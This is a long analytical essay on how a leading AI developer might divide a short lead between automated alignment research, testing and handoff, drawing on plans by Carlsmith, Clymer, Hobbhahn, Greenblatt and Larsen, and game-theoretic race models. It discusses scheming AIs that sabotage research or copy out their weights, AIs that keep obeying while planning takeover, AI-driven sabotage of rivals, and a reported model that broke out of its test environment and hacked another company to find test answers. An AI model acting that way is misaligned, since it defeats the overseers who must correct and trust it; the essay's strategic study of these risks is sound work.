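Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it, and alignment needs all three. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science, people also have to interpret results, but further experiments can show who was right. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much of the strategic thinking about AI safety, people can only think and argue, and they often never agree.

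AI has made the most progress in alignment research on tasks where results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that automated researchers could significantly reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. *Takes on automating alignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic project in which models outperformed human researchers on an alignment task by trying many experiments and keeping whatever raised the score. The post suggests that people could have won with the same number of experiments. That is a fair point about talent, but a developer with a six-month lead mostly cares how many experiments it can finish in that time.

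The slower part of the research may be deciding what to work on. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research, while people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and choose between directions. He thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. If a tenth of a programme that would take people ten years still has to be done at human speed, that part alone takes twelve months, however fast AI does the rest. To fit within a six-month lead, the human share has to be below 5 percent. Once there are thousands of AI researchers, reducing that share shortens the programme more than adding thousands more.

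Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that safely does expert-level alignment research without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he expects such advances to matter on the way to a safe superintelligence, so the AIs would have to help make them during the window.

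Evaluation problems can also slow capability research, which would leave more time. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, and from the money companies will spend on solving those problems. But capability research has more numerical measures of progress. If AI automates it first, much of the window may be gone before AI can do alignment research equally well.

A scheming AI, which pretends to cooperate while working to gain power, could sabotage its research as well as hold back its best ideas. Scientific reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes and have little practice catching errors designed to get past them, so they would need to check the AI's work more carefully and more slowly. The AI could also copy its weights out of the company, which could end the research window immediately.

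Carlsmith sees three ways to get good research despite this. The AIs may not be schemers. If they are, developers may be able to detect the scheming and train it out. Failing that, developers could make scheming AIs do research that people can check thoroughly, while blocking the AIs' chances to escape or do other harm. He finds this last option frightening and would use it only until the research makes it possible to rule out scheming.

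In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming. If expert-level AI researchers came soon, he expected them to resemble those models, so a short timeline would help in this one respect. But the leader still needs time to establish that it can trust its AIs. If this takes two months of a six-month lead, each of Finnveden's virtual researchers has five years to work instead of seven and a half.

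Shortages of resources can delay the start of the research or slow it afterwards. Alignment lacks good training examples and has few experts who can give feedback. Getting an AI to do a particular job well also takes a lot of dull engineering, which Carlsmith calls "shlep". Once the AI researchers exist, they need chips to run on, so a company that keeps half its chips for paying customers can run only half as many researchers.

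Carlsmith says that developers have to address these problems by investing in safety research and making time for it, and he offers no cleverer remedy. The faster AI does this research, the less time everyone must spend holding back capabilities. He still regards extra time as extremely valuable, because he thinks rushing the research while AI is already accelerating its own development would be extremely dangerous.

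### Plans for a company with a few months

Two plans from January 2025 assume much less time than Karnofsky allowed. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer (2025) writes for another imaginary company called Magma, which is within a few months of the most advanced developers and may not be ahead of anyone. He assumes AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year.

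Clymer's Magma begins by racing. Like Finnveden's leader, it protects its position early so that it can use it later. Until AI triples the speed of research on AI software, Magma slows down by no more than about 5 percent for safety. Clymer argues that AI won't yet be very dangerous at this stage and that other companies wouldn't slow down just because Magma did. More advanced models would also give Magma better AI researchers, more money and more influence. After the tripling, he expects slowing down to become the better choice at some point, but he can't say when.

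Clymer expects most safety progress to happen in this final period. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, it will produce more than six years' worth of progress in that time. He doesn't require Magma to halt during those months, so its lead can be shorter than eight months. He thinks companies would waste much of the help if it arrived suddenly, because very few people have thought hard about how to judge whether an AI is safe. He therefore wants Magma to spend most of its early safety budget on preparation, including chip security features that take years to develop.

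Magma's next step depends on its situation. Clymer would always choose a joint pause of more than about four months if the leading developers might agree to one. Otherwise, Clymer makes two tentative recommendations. A company that is keeping up should aim to hand its research over to AI that is at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff. A company that is about to fall far behind should stop advancing its models and put all its resources into safety research and warning the public. If it is six months behind, it may have only a few months to do this before it can no longer influence the leaders' systems.

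The other plan, *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, is for a company that expects AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay it by more than three months. Hobbhahn deliberately assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing. He expects AI companies to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028, close to Finnveden's range of estimates.

Under these conditions, he says, a company needs at least two things. First, it has to protect its model weights and research secrets well enough that neither a thief nor the model itself can take them. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, say by ten times, must not be scheming successfully. The company can then use this AI to do a hundred years' worth of human work on safety in less than a year and apply the results to its next system. Both requirements take work in advance, so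 a company that waits until it has automated its research will be too late.

A three-month lead would allow two and a half years of research at Clymer's tenfold speed-up, or 25 years at the hundredfold speed-up Hobbhahn describes. At the tenfold speed-up, a company would need a lead of two and a half years to do the same 25 years of research. Neither Clymer nor Hobbhahn derives the speed-up from measurements, so estimates of how much research fits into a short lead are much less certain than the number of months suggests.

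One reader of Hobbhahn's plan objected that it leaves out governments, which might react sooner than he assumes and could slow the race or take over security. A commenter on *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman's list of what an AI developer has to get right, hopes for over three years between the first AIs that can replace human researchers and when developers have to build far more capable ones to stay competitive. Three years is twelve times the delay that Hobbhahn's company would accept. The commenter would use a great deal of AI labour to gain this time, partly by demonstrating the dangers clearly enough that others become willing to coordinate.

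## How a leading company would divide a lead of 1 to 12 months

The commenter who hoped for more than three years was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2026 he and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap for a leading company with far less time, which competitors will overtake within 1 to 12 months. The roadmap accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap is for a world where they have no such agreement.

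Greenblatt and Larsen assume that the leading company is responsible. Its managers would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead and would take large risks to keep their lead. Even with such a leader, Greenblatt and Larsen think their plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They call the plan a very rough draft and expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

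### The four phases

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It ends when AI makes AI researchers more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Clymer's Magma starts to reconsider its speed at a similar point. During this phase, the AIs are too weak to threaten humanity by themselves or to speed up safety research very much.

In the second phase, the company keeps training stronger models and uses them for safety research. The models are now capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger. Greenblatt expects them to make safety research about three times as fast, on average, while AI's speed-up of capability research rises from 3-fold to 15-fold. In one version of the estimate, he raises the capability speed-up to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety speed-up of 1.9-fold at the start and 5.1-fold at the end.

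Leike expected alignment research to gain more from automation than capability research would. Greenblatt agrees that extra labour is worth more in safety research, but he thinks AI will be worse at it than at capability research, because the problems are less clearly defined and the results are harder to check.

The third phase is the pause, in which the company spends most of its lead. It ends with handoff, which begins the fourth phase.

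### Why the pause comes late

The pause starts when a model is capable enough for handoff, whether or not it is trustworthy. It must at least be able to automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. A scheming model could also meet this threshold, so the company uses the pause to find out whether its model is scheming and, if so, to fix it. Larsen gives an 80 percent chance that such models would make capability research 5 to 100 times as fast, a guess he calls pretty uncertain.

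The main reason to wait this long seems to be that better AIs do more research in each month of pause. As a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula, a six-month pause would produce just under a year's worth of safety research if the company stopped at the end of the first phase, and between 16 months' and eight years' worth if it stopped at Larsen's threshold. These figures are probably a little high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind as the models improve.

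Waiting even longer would probably gain little. The models could already do the work, and people would have to hold them back to follow what they were doing. More capable models are also more likely to scheme successfully. The argument assumes that the danger before the threshold is fairly small compared with the danger after it. If people might lose control of the models earlier, an earlier pause looks better, but Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some of that risk to keep more time for preparing handoff.

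A company with an unusually large lead could pause both before the threshold and at it. Poor security can also favor slowing down early. If Chinese developers advance mostly by stealing American models and methods, they slow down when the Americans do, as a follower does in Gan's model. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage without stealing and keep almost all of their lead.

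The company would have reason to extend the pause if it found signs of scheming, and to shorten it if a rival were catching up quickly. It could also use up its whole lead, let a competitor overtake it, and offer its safety methods to whichever company reaches handoff first. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would allow this, and they think the competitor might not use the methods.

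Another way to avoid trusting AIs would be to run copies of human brains on computers, so that people could work at AI speed. The roadmap's very tentative guess is that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which is longer than a lead of 1 to 12 months would allow.

### What has to be left after handoff

The AIs need part of the original lead to deal with competitors after handoff. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Julian Stastny estimate that the AIs would have a more than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about one month of lead, though they put a question mark after the number. The estimate assumes that the AIs aren't scheming and are already good at the work, so it leaves out most of what could go wrong before handoff and doesn't conflict with the roadmap's pessimistic conclusion.

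They also expect people to need at least a few months to work out how to make handoff safe. If the company sets aside three months for this and one for the AIs, it needs a four-month lead. It can do some of the preparation in the second phase, before it starts using up its lead. But a company with a one-month lead has no time left for a pause if it reserves that month for the AIs.

The AIs may need more than a month of lead, because at each step they must do safety work as well as make their successors more capable. Redwood Research uses three months as an example of the total extra lead this could require. The company doesn't need to have all of it at handoff if the AIs can gain time as they go, for example by making deals with rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect anyone to know the right amount in advance, so the company will have to guess how to split its lead.

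*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that progress might slow down within a couple of weeks of handoff to AIs. The AIs would also be frightened by the speed of progress, and they might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown. Rivals might also trust the AIs more if they can inspect the AIs' code. One reader objected that this is an old idea that fits current systems badly, because today's AIs can't interpret their own weights. The post also allows that progress might instead become far faster.

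According to Redwood Research, waiting for a more capable model is a poor way to save time. Such a model might work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but people would still need a few months to prepare first. Suppose they need four months, and the AIs then do work that would take people 20 months. The AIs would need one month at 20 times human speed and about a day at 500 times, so the total would fall only from five months to about four.

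The saving is much larger if more work is left. Work that would take people ten years takes the slower AIs six months, which makes the total ten months instead of a little over four. Greenblatt and Stastny answer that the first AIs can decide for themselves whether to hand over to faster ones.

A company may also find it hard to tell when handoff has happened. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2040, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when the AIs could turn on them and they are relying on the AIs not to. They hand off decisions when the AIs run things on their own. In one of his scenarios, AIs that plan to take over keep obeying orders for at least several months while executives and politicians still argue about what to do. A company that plans to finish its safety checks before the AIs start making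 decisions could therefore finish them months too late.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect something like this to happen by default. They think companies will make their models too capable too quickly, and will delay handoff because they want people to stay involved. Eventually, in their view, people will be too slow to follow events, and AIs will be in charge without anyone having decided when that should happen.

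### A century of work in three months

A post from September 2026 puts numbers on Greenblatt's argument for handing off early. In its example, a rival is three months from runaway improvement of its AI software. To deal with this safely, the leader needs breakthroughs in machine learning, philosophy and other fields that would normally take 25 to 125 years. Dividing the work by the lead gives the speed-up the leader needs:

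25 years / 0.25 years = 100

125 years / 0.25 years = 500

The post then lists where the speed could come from. The AIs think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers makes the work another 10 to 20 times as fast, and working around the clock adds a factor of three. The product is

50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500

at the low end and 3,000 at the high end. Even at 1,500, the AIs could do 125 years of work in one month and have two months to spare.

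The post cautiously assumes that a hundredfold increase in staff speeds the work up only 10 to 20 times, whereas Finnveden counted every additional researcher in full. But the speedup factors apply only to thinking, so testing would take additional time. If the AIs also thought only ten times as fast as people, the combined speedup would be 300 to 600 times, and 125 years of work would take about 2.5 to 5 months, which is most of the three months or more.

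With people checking the work, the post guesses that the speed-up would be about 10. To check it properly, they would have to read the research, learn the new methods and develop a feel for them, which is roughly as hard as doing the research. Here is how much work would fit into different leads:

| Lead | 10 times as fast | 500 times as fast | 1,500 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 42 years | 125 years |
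| 3 months | 2.5 years | 125 years | 375 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 500 years | 1,500 years |

At a speed-up of 10, a 12-month lead allows 10 years of work, less than half of the smallest amount in the example, 25 years. The leader would need two and a half years to do that much, and twelve and a half to do 125 years of work. The post favors handoff for this reason, although nobody would then be likely to catch the AIs if they were scheming. It therefore recommends handing off to the weakest models that can do the job, since they are less likely to scheme and using them leaves more of the lead for testing.

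The case for handoff depends heavily on the assumption that the necessary work would take people 25 to 125 years. If it would take them only five years, AIs that people check could finish it in six months, and a company with a seven-month lead wouldn't need to stop checking their work.

The models must also be good enough at research whose answers are hard to test. The post assumes that the judgement of top human experts is sufficient, but that AIs noticeably below this level would go astray however long they worked. A co-author of *AI 2040 Plan A* agreed with a reader that it may be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

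If this ability arrives late, the company has to train more dangerous models before it can hand off. The September post and Redwood Research therefore recommend that researchers improve it early. AI companies have less reason to work on it than on their models' programming ability, which earns money and is easier to train.

### How delay can use up the lead

The company in the September post divides its lead between training its models, testing and correcting them, and letting them work. More testing makes the company less likely to hand off to schemers, but leaves the AIs less time to finish. If the company tests for too long, its current models can no longer meet the deadline and it has to train bigger ones. Training those uses up more of the lead, so the company may soon need even bigger models.

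Suppose the deadline is six months away. The work would take people 50 years, and the leader's AIs are 200 times as fast, so they need three months. That leaves three months for testing, but the company takes three and a half. With two and a half months left, it spends a month training a model that works 400 times as fast as people. The new model needs a month and a half, which is exactly the time remaining, but it hasn't been tested. After one more month of testing, the company has half a month left and needs a model that works 1,200 times as fast as people.

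At each turn the company has less time to test a model that is better at deceiving it. It could have avoided this by handing off to the first model after three months, if it had been willing to accept the evidence it had by then. But it wouldn't know in advance that the work would take 50 years, so it couldn't calculate when to stop testing.

In some cases the company might hand off despite bad evidence. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, one of the Redwood post's authors wrote that it may well be right to give up control when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse.

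### Objections to handing off early

The September post lists several ways its argument could fail. The most obvious is that the leading company may be unreasonable and simply race ahead, in which case advice about how to divide its lead is useless.

Another objection is that the calculation treats a handoff to schemers after one month as no worse than one after six. In the extra five months, the rival might run into trouble, governments might step in, or the developers might agree to slow down. If the chance of such a rescue were 5 percent each month, waiting five months would give a 23 percent chance of one, which an early handoff to schemers would forfeit. The objection is strongest when the evidence about the AIs is poor, because handing off is then riskiest and a rescue most valuable.

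The argument for small models could also be wrong. Bigger models might need fewer training examples, so people could prepare and grade each example more carefully, which might make the models less likely to scheme. The company would then have less reason to hurry. But theft of a stronger AI researcher's weights would shorten the lead more, so it is risky to build one and leave it unused.

Companies might also choose the handoff date regardless of what their models can do. If a company trains until a fixed date, improving its models' judgement doesn't bring handoff forward and may help them scheme. If it never hands off, human checking still limits the research, so the better models bring little benefit and much the same danger. The post also warns that company leaders or a government could use AIs with good strategic judgement to seize power. Checking the AIs more carefully wouldn't prevent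 this, because those people could switch the checks off.

The author's deeper worry is that the conclusion depends on too many unknown numbers, and that developers might do better to follow simple rules, such as not doing things they expect to cause a catastrophe. Their best guess is still that Greenblatt's arguments are broadly right.

### One month or three years

Greenblatt asked for much more time when he commented on Bowman's *The Checklist* (September 2024). He wanted three years after the AIs had earned people's trust, and had in mind 5 to 10 years for the whole dangerous period. He thought the United States and its allies would have to enforce the delay, and doubted the companies could arrange it themselves.

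The three years Greenblatt wanted as a wide margin is 36 times as long as the month in the Redwood estimate. That month is his and Stastny's guess at what might be enough for AIs that start well and can gain more time by themselves. If those AIs thought at 30 times human speed, the month would also give each of them the equivalent of two and a half years to think.

With a longer period, the company would also have to take less on trust. At the September post's speed-up of 10, three years is enough for 30 years of research with people checking it throughout. That covers the low end of the post's range but not the high end of 125 years. With a lead of 12 months or less, the company can't complete even the low end without handing off the research to AIs.

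### Stopping the rivals after the research

Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways the AIs might prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence after handoff. They could give competitors a method for aligning it, which works if the method requires few enough resources that companies in a hurry will use it. If it requires too many, the AIs could try to outrun everyone, first in software and then in technologies such as nanotechnology. They could also stop competitors through regulation or sabotage.

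Regulation could bar every other company from building advanced AI, or make them all use the expensive method. Sabotage could mean hacking rival projects or giving rivals' AIs secret loyalties. At the extreme, the leading company could take over the world.

In both cases the leader is attempting what a pivotal act is supposed to achieve, but it does the alignment research first. It therefore needs time for both. In the notation from the first section, and if one follows the other, the condition becomes

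W / s + T + E < L

In the earlier six-month example, research and testing took five months, leaving one month to stop the rivals. If the AIs needed equipment that took eight weeks to make, as the vaccine batch did in the earlier objection, they would be about a month late.

The company can save time by starting to help governments detect secret AI projects and verify agreements before the research is finished. Greenblatt and Larsen want AIs to help with this during the second and third phases, but they caution that AIs may not be very useful for some of it until well after the second phase has begun.

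If the company acts alone, E depends mostly on what its AIs can do. Greenblatt opposed acting alone in the discussion of *The Checklist*. He has a policy of not recommending massive crimes, and he saw no plausible plan that avoided them without at least some US government involvement. If the company has to wait for officials to act, faster AIs may help it persuade them, but E still includes the time the government takes to decide and to enforce its decision.

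## The view that no single decisive act is needed

The plans so far all require the leader to finish something before a reckless rival catches up. Paul Christiano disagrees with this framing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided because aligned AI can make the world safer in many steps, none of which has to be decisive.

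Aligned systems can advance alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They can also use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. These plausibly include insecure computers and profitable work that nobody is doing yet. If aligned AIs have already secured the computers and taken the work, a rogue AI will grow more slowly and people will have longer to stop it.

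Christiano expects the world to become unrecognizable within years of AI starting to have a large impact, and sees a real chance that it will take only months. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects AI to get gradually better at research, with no threshold at which it suddenly starts improving itself. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will have either transformed research or killed everyone by more ordinary means.

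On this view the leader gets a lot of help from AI before its systems become lethal, but this doesn't lengthen the window, because AI speeds up capability research too. Christiano also says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so his reply is better evidence that Yudkowsky is overconfident than that the gradual approach would work.

### Many extensions instead of one

Suppose that alignment will take ten years and a reckless rival will have a dangerous system in two. A pivotal act has to add eight years at once. Smaller measures could add them gradually. If each year of effort pushes the deadline back by x years, the deadline arrives after

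2 / (1 − x)

years. When x is 0.5, that is four years. At 0.8 it is the full ten, and at 1 or above the deadline never arrives. One defender of the gradual view thought people could plausibly gain more than a year per year even without AI's help. Faster research lowers the requirement. If AI doubles the pace of alignment work, the ten years become five, and x has to be only 0.6.

The danger may also be a risk that recurs every year, with no fixed date. If that risk is 20 percent a year, the chance of getting through five years is 33 percent. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to 59 percent, even if nobody stops any project.

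With this approach, if one measure fails, some time is lost but not everything is ruined. But the measures have to keep working as AI speeds up, and a law that takes two years to pass won't help in a takeoff that lasts one. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano guessed a 15 percent chance of a singularity (runaway technological progress driven by AI) by 2030, and 40 percent by 2040. A commenter replied that if he thought a singularity by 2030 was as likely as not, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and fewer useful warnings. Small measures would then have less time to add up.

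### Small leads that grow

Another objection is that postponing the danger doesn't end it. If AI systems can use what they gain to grow faster, a slight difference in growth rates eventually becomes a huge difference in power. For example, two projects might start with equal capability, with one doubling every five months and the other every six. After five years the first has doubled twelve times and the second ten, so the first is four times as capable. If both grow ten times as fast, the same gap opens in six months, which may be too little time for others to copy what the faster one is doing. The world therefore has to reach a state in which nobody can gain such a lead, and people who make this objection think any plan for getting there will look a lot like a pivotal act.

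The research organisation Forethought examined a version of this for national economies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), AI lets countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so the larger economy grows faster. The model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the speed. Give one country an output of 1.2 and another an output of 1. By the time the smaller economy has doubled, the larger is 1.5 times its size. When the smaller has grown fivefold, the larger is six times its size.

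This assumes that the countries neither trade nor copy each other. If the others trade among themselves, they grow as one bloc, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks it could pass half by leading on AI, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the industrial revolution. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because followers can adopt inventions that the leader had to develop. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It considers a single company less likely to manage this, but calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

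I think the objection shows that the gradual approach needs an end state, but not that one developer has to produce it. Controls enforced by many governments could produce it, and so could an alignment method that everyone adopts. The method could not slow the growth of safe systems much, though. If it makes safe systems double every six months while unsafe ones double every five months, the unsafe ones pull ahead, as in the example.

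### How a planned act can shorten the lead

Critch accepts the end state as a goal but objects to one company planning to impose it. He agrees with Yudkowsky that if other AGI projects are allowed to continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. But he doesn't think it follows that the first developer should destroy everyone else's hardware. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

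In the first of his two 2022 essays on the subject, Critch describes what would happen inside a company that spent years preparing for a pivotal act. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries, so other institutions wouldn't want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it did get a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the company down or defend themselves.

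The second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that rivals would fear the company might destroy the world by mistake, which would make them more desperate to "get there first" with an act of their own. The condition A + E < L then becomes harder to meet, because the company loses collaborators who could have shortened the alignment work, A, and its rivals shorten the lead, L.

This can start long before the act, because a company can't easily hide such a plan from everyone it hires. Suppose a rival is six months behind and the plan leaks two years before the leader's system is ready. If fear makes the rival work 25 percent faster, it does 30 months of work in that time, which erases the lead unless the leader also speeds up. The 25 percent is invented, and Critch doesn't estimate the effect. He was relieved that no successful AI company seemed to be planning a pivotal act,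 which also means there was no case to measure.

States may react more strongly than companies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rival states would rationally see its development as a threat to their existence and as grounds for espionage and military intervention. Christiano similarly argues about pivotal acts that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to feel threatened. He thinks ordinary attempts to influence policy are much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive.

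Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the internet far more secure and includes a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down hardware running rogue AI. Several states and companies could design, build and install the parts.

Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. Another commenter thought the emitters would be missiles with a different warhead, and wondered whether the system would fire one into China or Russia.

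The process might also take too long. A commenter on Critch's essay expected careful projects to already be slower than reckless ones, so any extra step would make them more likely to finish late or cut corners. The commenter compared this to the American ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. The commenter also worried that if pivotal acts became shameful to discuss, a company that turned out to need one would have to improvise it at the last minute.

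### One coin or two

*Claim*, a forum post by the user yefreitor, models Critch's worry as a game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. Building AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both. Otherwise, the winner gets u₁ and the other developer gets a smaller u₂. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so without a catastrophe each gets (u₁ + u₂)/2 on average.

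If the winner can carry out a pivotal act, it stops the other project and there is only one toss. Otherwise, when both race, both systems get built and there are two tosses, and either can cause the catastrophe. With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.6, one developer can expect these results:

| Chance of catastrophe per toss | Both race, one toss | Both race, two tosses | Only the rival races | Only this developer races |
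|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 60% | −0.28 | −0.71 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

In the 20 percent row, if the winner can stop the loser, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. If the winner can't stop the loser, a developer still does better by racing when its rival holds back (0.60 for racing against 0 for holding back), but not when its rival races (0.15 against 0.28), so one races and the other stays out. The total risk is 20 percent in both cases because each involves a single toss.

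In the 60 percent row, a credible pivotal act makes a race possible by removing the danger of the second toss. With two tosses, each developer does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither races. With one toss, a developer whose rival races loses less by racing too (−0.28) than by holding back (−0.36). Both holding back is still stable, but so is both racing, which carries a 60 percent risk of catastrophe.

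The post was written without a careful check of the algebra. Its payoffs and conditions for a stable outcome are correct, but it is wrong to claim that, with one toss, mutual restraint never survives a small chance that the other side races by mistake. At 60 percent it does, because holding back remains the better choice until the chance that the rival races reaches about 71 percent.

When a rival is racing anyway, a single toss carries the same risk whether or not the other developer joins in, so only the prize affects that developer's decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a more general version of this result and concludes that a bigger shared catastrophe doesn't deter developers once a race has begun. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that states will choose to pause if they think the catastrophe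 would be bad enough. The two results differ partly because Tan starts with a rival that is already accelerating, while Roussel and colleagues let both sides choose. Both results fit the 60 percent row, where either restraint or a race holds if it comes first.

### Rivals who trust the leader

One reply to Critch is that well-meaning developers should be about equally happy for any of them to win, so they have no reason to race each other. In the game, u₂ then equals u₁, so a developer gains nothing by joining a race.

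Trust would rarely be that complete. If u₂ is 0.95, joining the race is still slightly better than holding back, at 0.58 against 0.56. But in the game, racing together is no more dangerous than racing alone, whereas hurried developers would probably take less care. If u₂ is 0.95, holding back becomes the better choice once racing together raises the risk from 20 to just over 21 percent. If u₂ is 0.6, the risk has to reach 29 percent. So even partial trust could prevent a race.

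The people who make this reply don't want anyone to found a company to carry out a pivotal act. They want a well-meaning team to act if it happens to get the chance, and they point out that people who want to seize power will ignore any norm against pivotal acts. But a rival that doesn't consider the team well-meaning would fear this willingness to act almost as much as a plan to do so. Christiano's objection implies that the team couldn't easily reassure the rival, because a promise to destroy only GPUs doesn't limit what the team's AI could do.

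Developers could instead agree in advance to share the winner's gains, which would raise u₂ without requiring anyone to trust the winner's motives. Tan calculates that a large enough share removes the incentive to deploy a system at an expected loss. Roussel and colleagues find that when winning brings a smaller advantage, states can fear catastrophe less and still keep to a mutual pause. Someone would still have to enforce the sharing agreement against a winner that has a superintelligence.

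### Whether automated research also frightens rivals

A leader that only wants to make its next system safe, and offers the results to everyone, threatens its rivals much less. They can still build their own systems, so the game still has a second toss. Sharing the results makes that toss safer, which is good in itself but also gives rivals more reason to race.

The leading company in Finnveden's plan is harder to tell apart from one that wants to win the race. It has to keep pace until it halts, so competitors see it racing at full speed and guarding its secrets. If its AIs might regulate or sabotage other projects after handoff, as Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap allows, rivals have the same reason to fear it as they would a company planning a pivotal act.

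The halt can instead give a competitor a reason to race. In "Subversion", one of the situations that Roussel and colleagues model, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The state behind it fears the catastrophe less, sees a small chance to overtake, and races. The model covers states choosing whether to pause, so it is only an analogy for a company that halts to do research. But the loss to such a company could be large. In the earlier six-month example, a reckless competitor that worked 20 percent faster after the halt would arrive in five months, just as the research finished.

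Announcing the halt early might persuade careful competitors to slow down too, but it would also tell a reckless one when to speed up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, knowing more about a rival's progress can make developers skimp on safety. The leader could keep the date secret, but then careful competitors would have to assume it was still racing.

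## The view that neither plan fits inside one developer's lead

None of the plans described so far assumes a lead of more than about two years. Some researchers think alignment will take much longer than that, even with a lot of help from AI. They conclude that governments have to provide the time by agreeing to make every developer slow down at once. The research window, R, would then last as long as the agreement held, and the leader's own lead would hardly matter.

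### A deal to delay superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but a deal between the United States and China delays it by ten years.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. The deal would ban developers from using automated AI research to race through many generations of models in a few months. Developers would have to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries would then reach about the same level, because nobody could get far ahead in secret. Each government could also destroy the other's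 newest data centres if the deal broke down.

Neither government has to trust the other. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could control the supply of new ones. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5 percent. All of these chips would go to data centres that the other country's inspectors could monitor. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

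From the early 2030s, the two governments would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at the level of top human experts, and AIs at that level would work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres. Around 2040, people would hand some powers to AIs they had good reason to trust. If alignment was still unsolved, the governments could leave the limit where it was.

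In the scenario, an American president who takes office in 2029 has four other options:

- **Race.** The companies automate their research as fast as they can.
- **Spend the lead.** Regulation slows the companies by a few months at most, so that China doesn't overtake them.
- **Spend the lead and sabotage China.** The United States also tries to damage Chinese AI projects, which makes the lead last longer but risks a wider conflict.
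- **Halt.** Governments shut down AI development indefinitely.

The first three may begin with negotiations. In AI Futures Project's short scenarios for them, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance.

### Why Kokotajlo thinks a few months is too short

When the interviewer asked why companies couldn't fix problems as they appeared, Kokotajlo answered that the worst ones might stay hidden. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, looking for the answers to its test. OpenAI could see that failure and work on it, but a more capable AI that was scheming would show no sign of a problem until it was too late to act.

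He also expects the delays to add up. Developers may change their basic methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and restart some training runs. Four interruptions of four months each would take 16 months, more than the longest single-company lead in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap.

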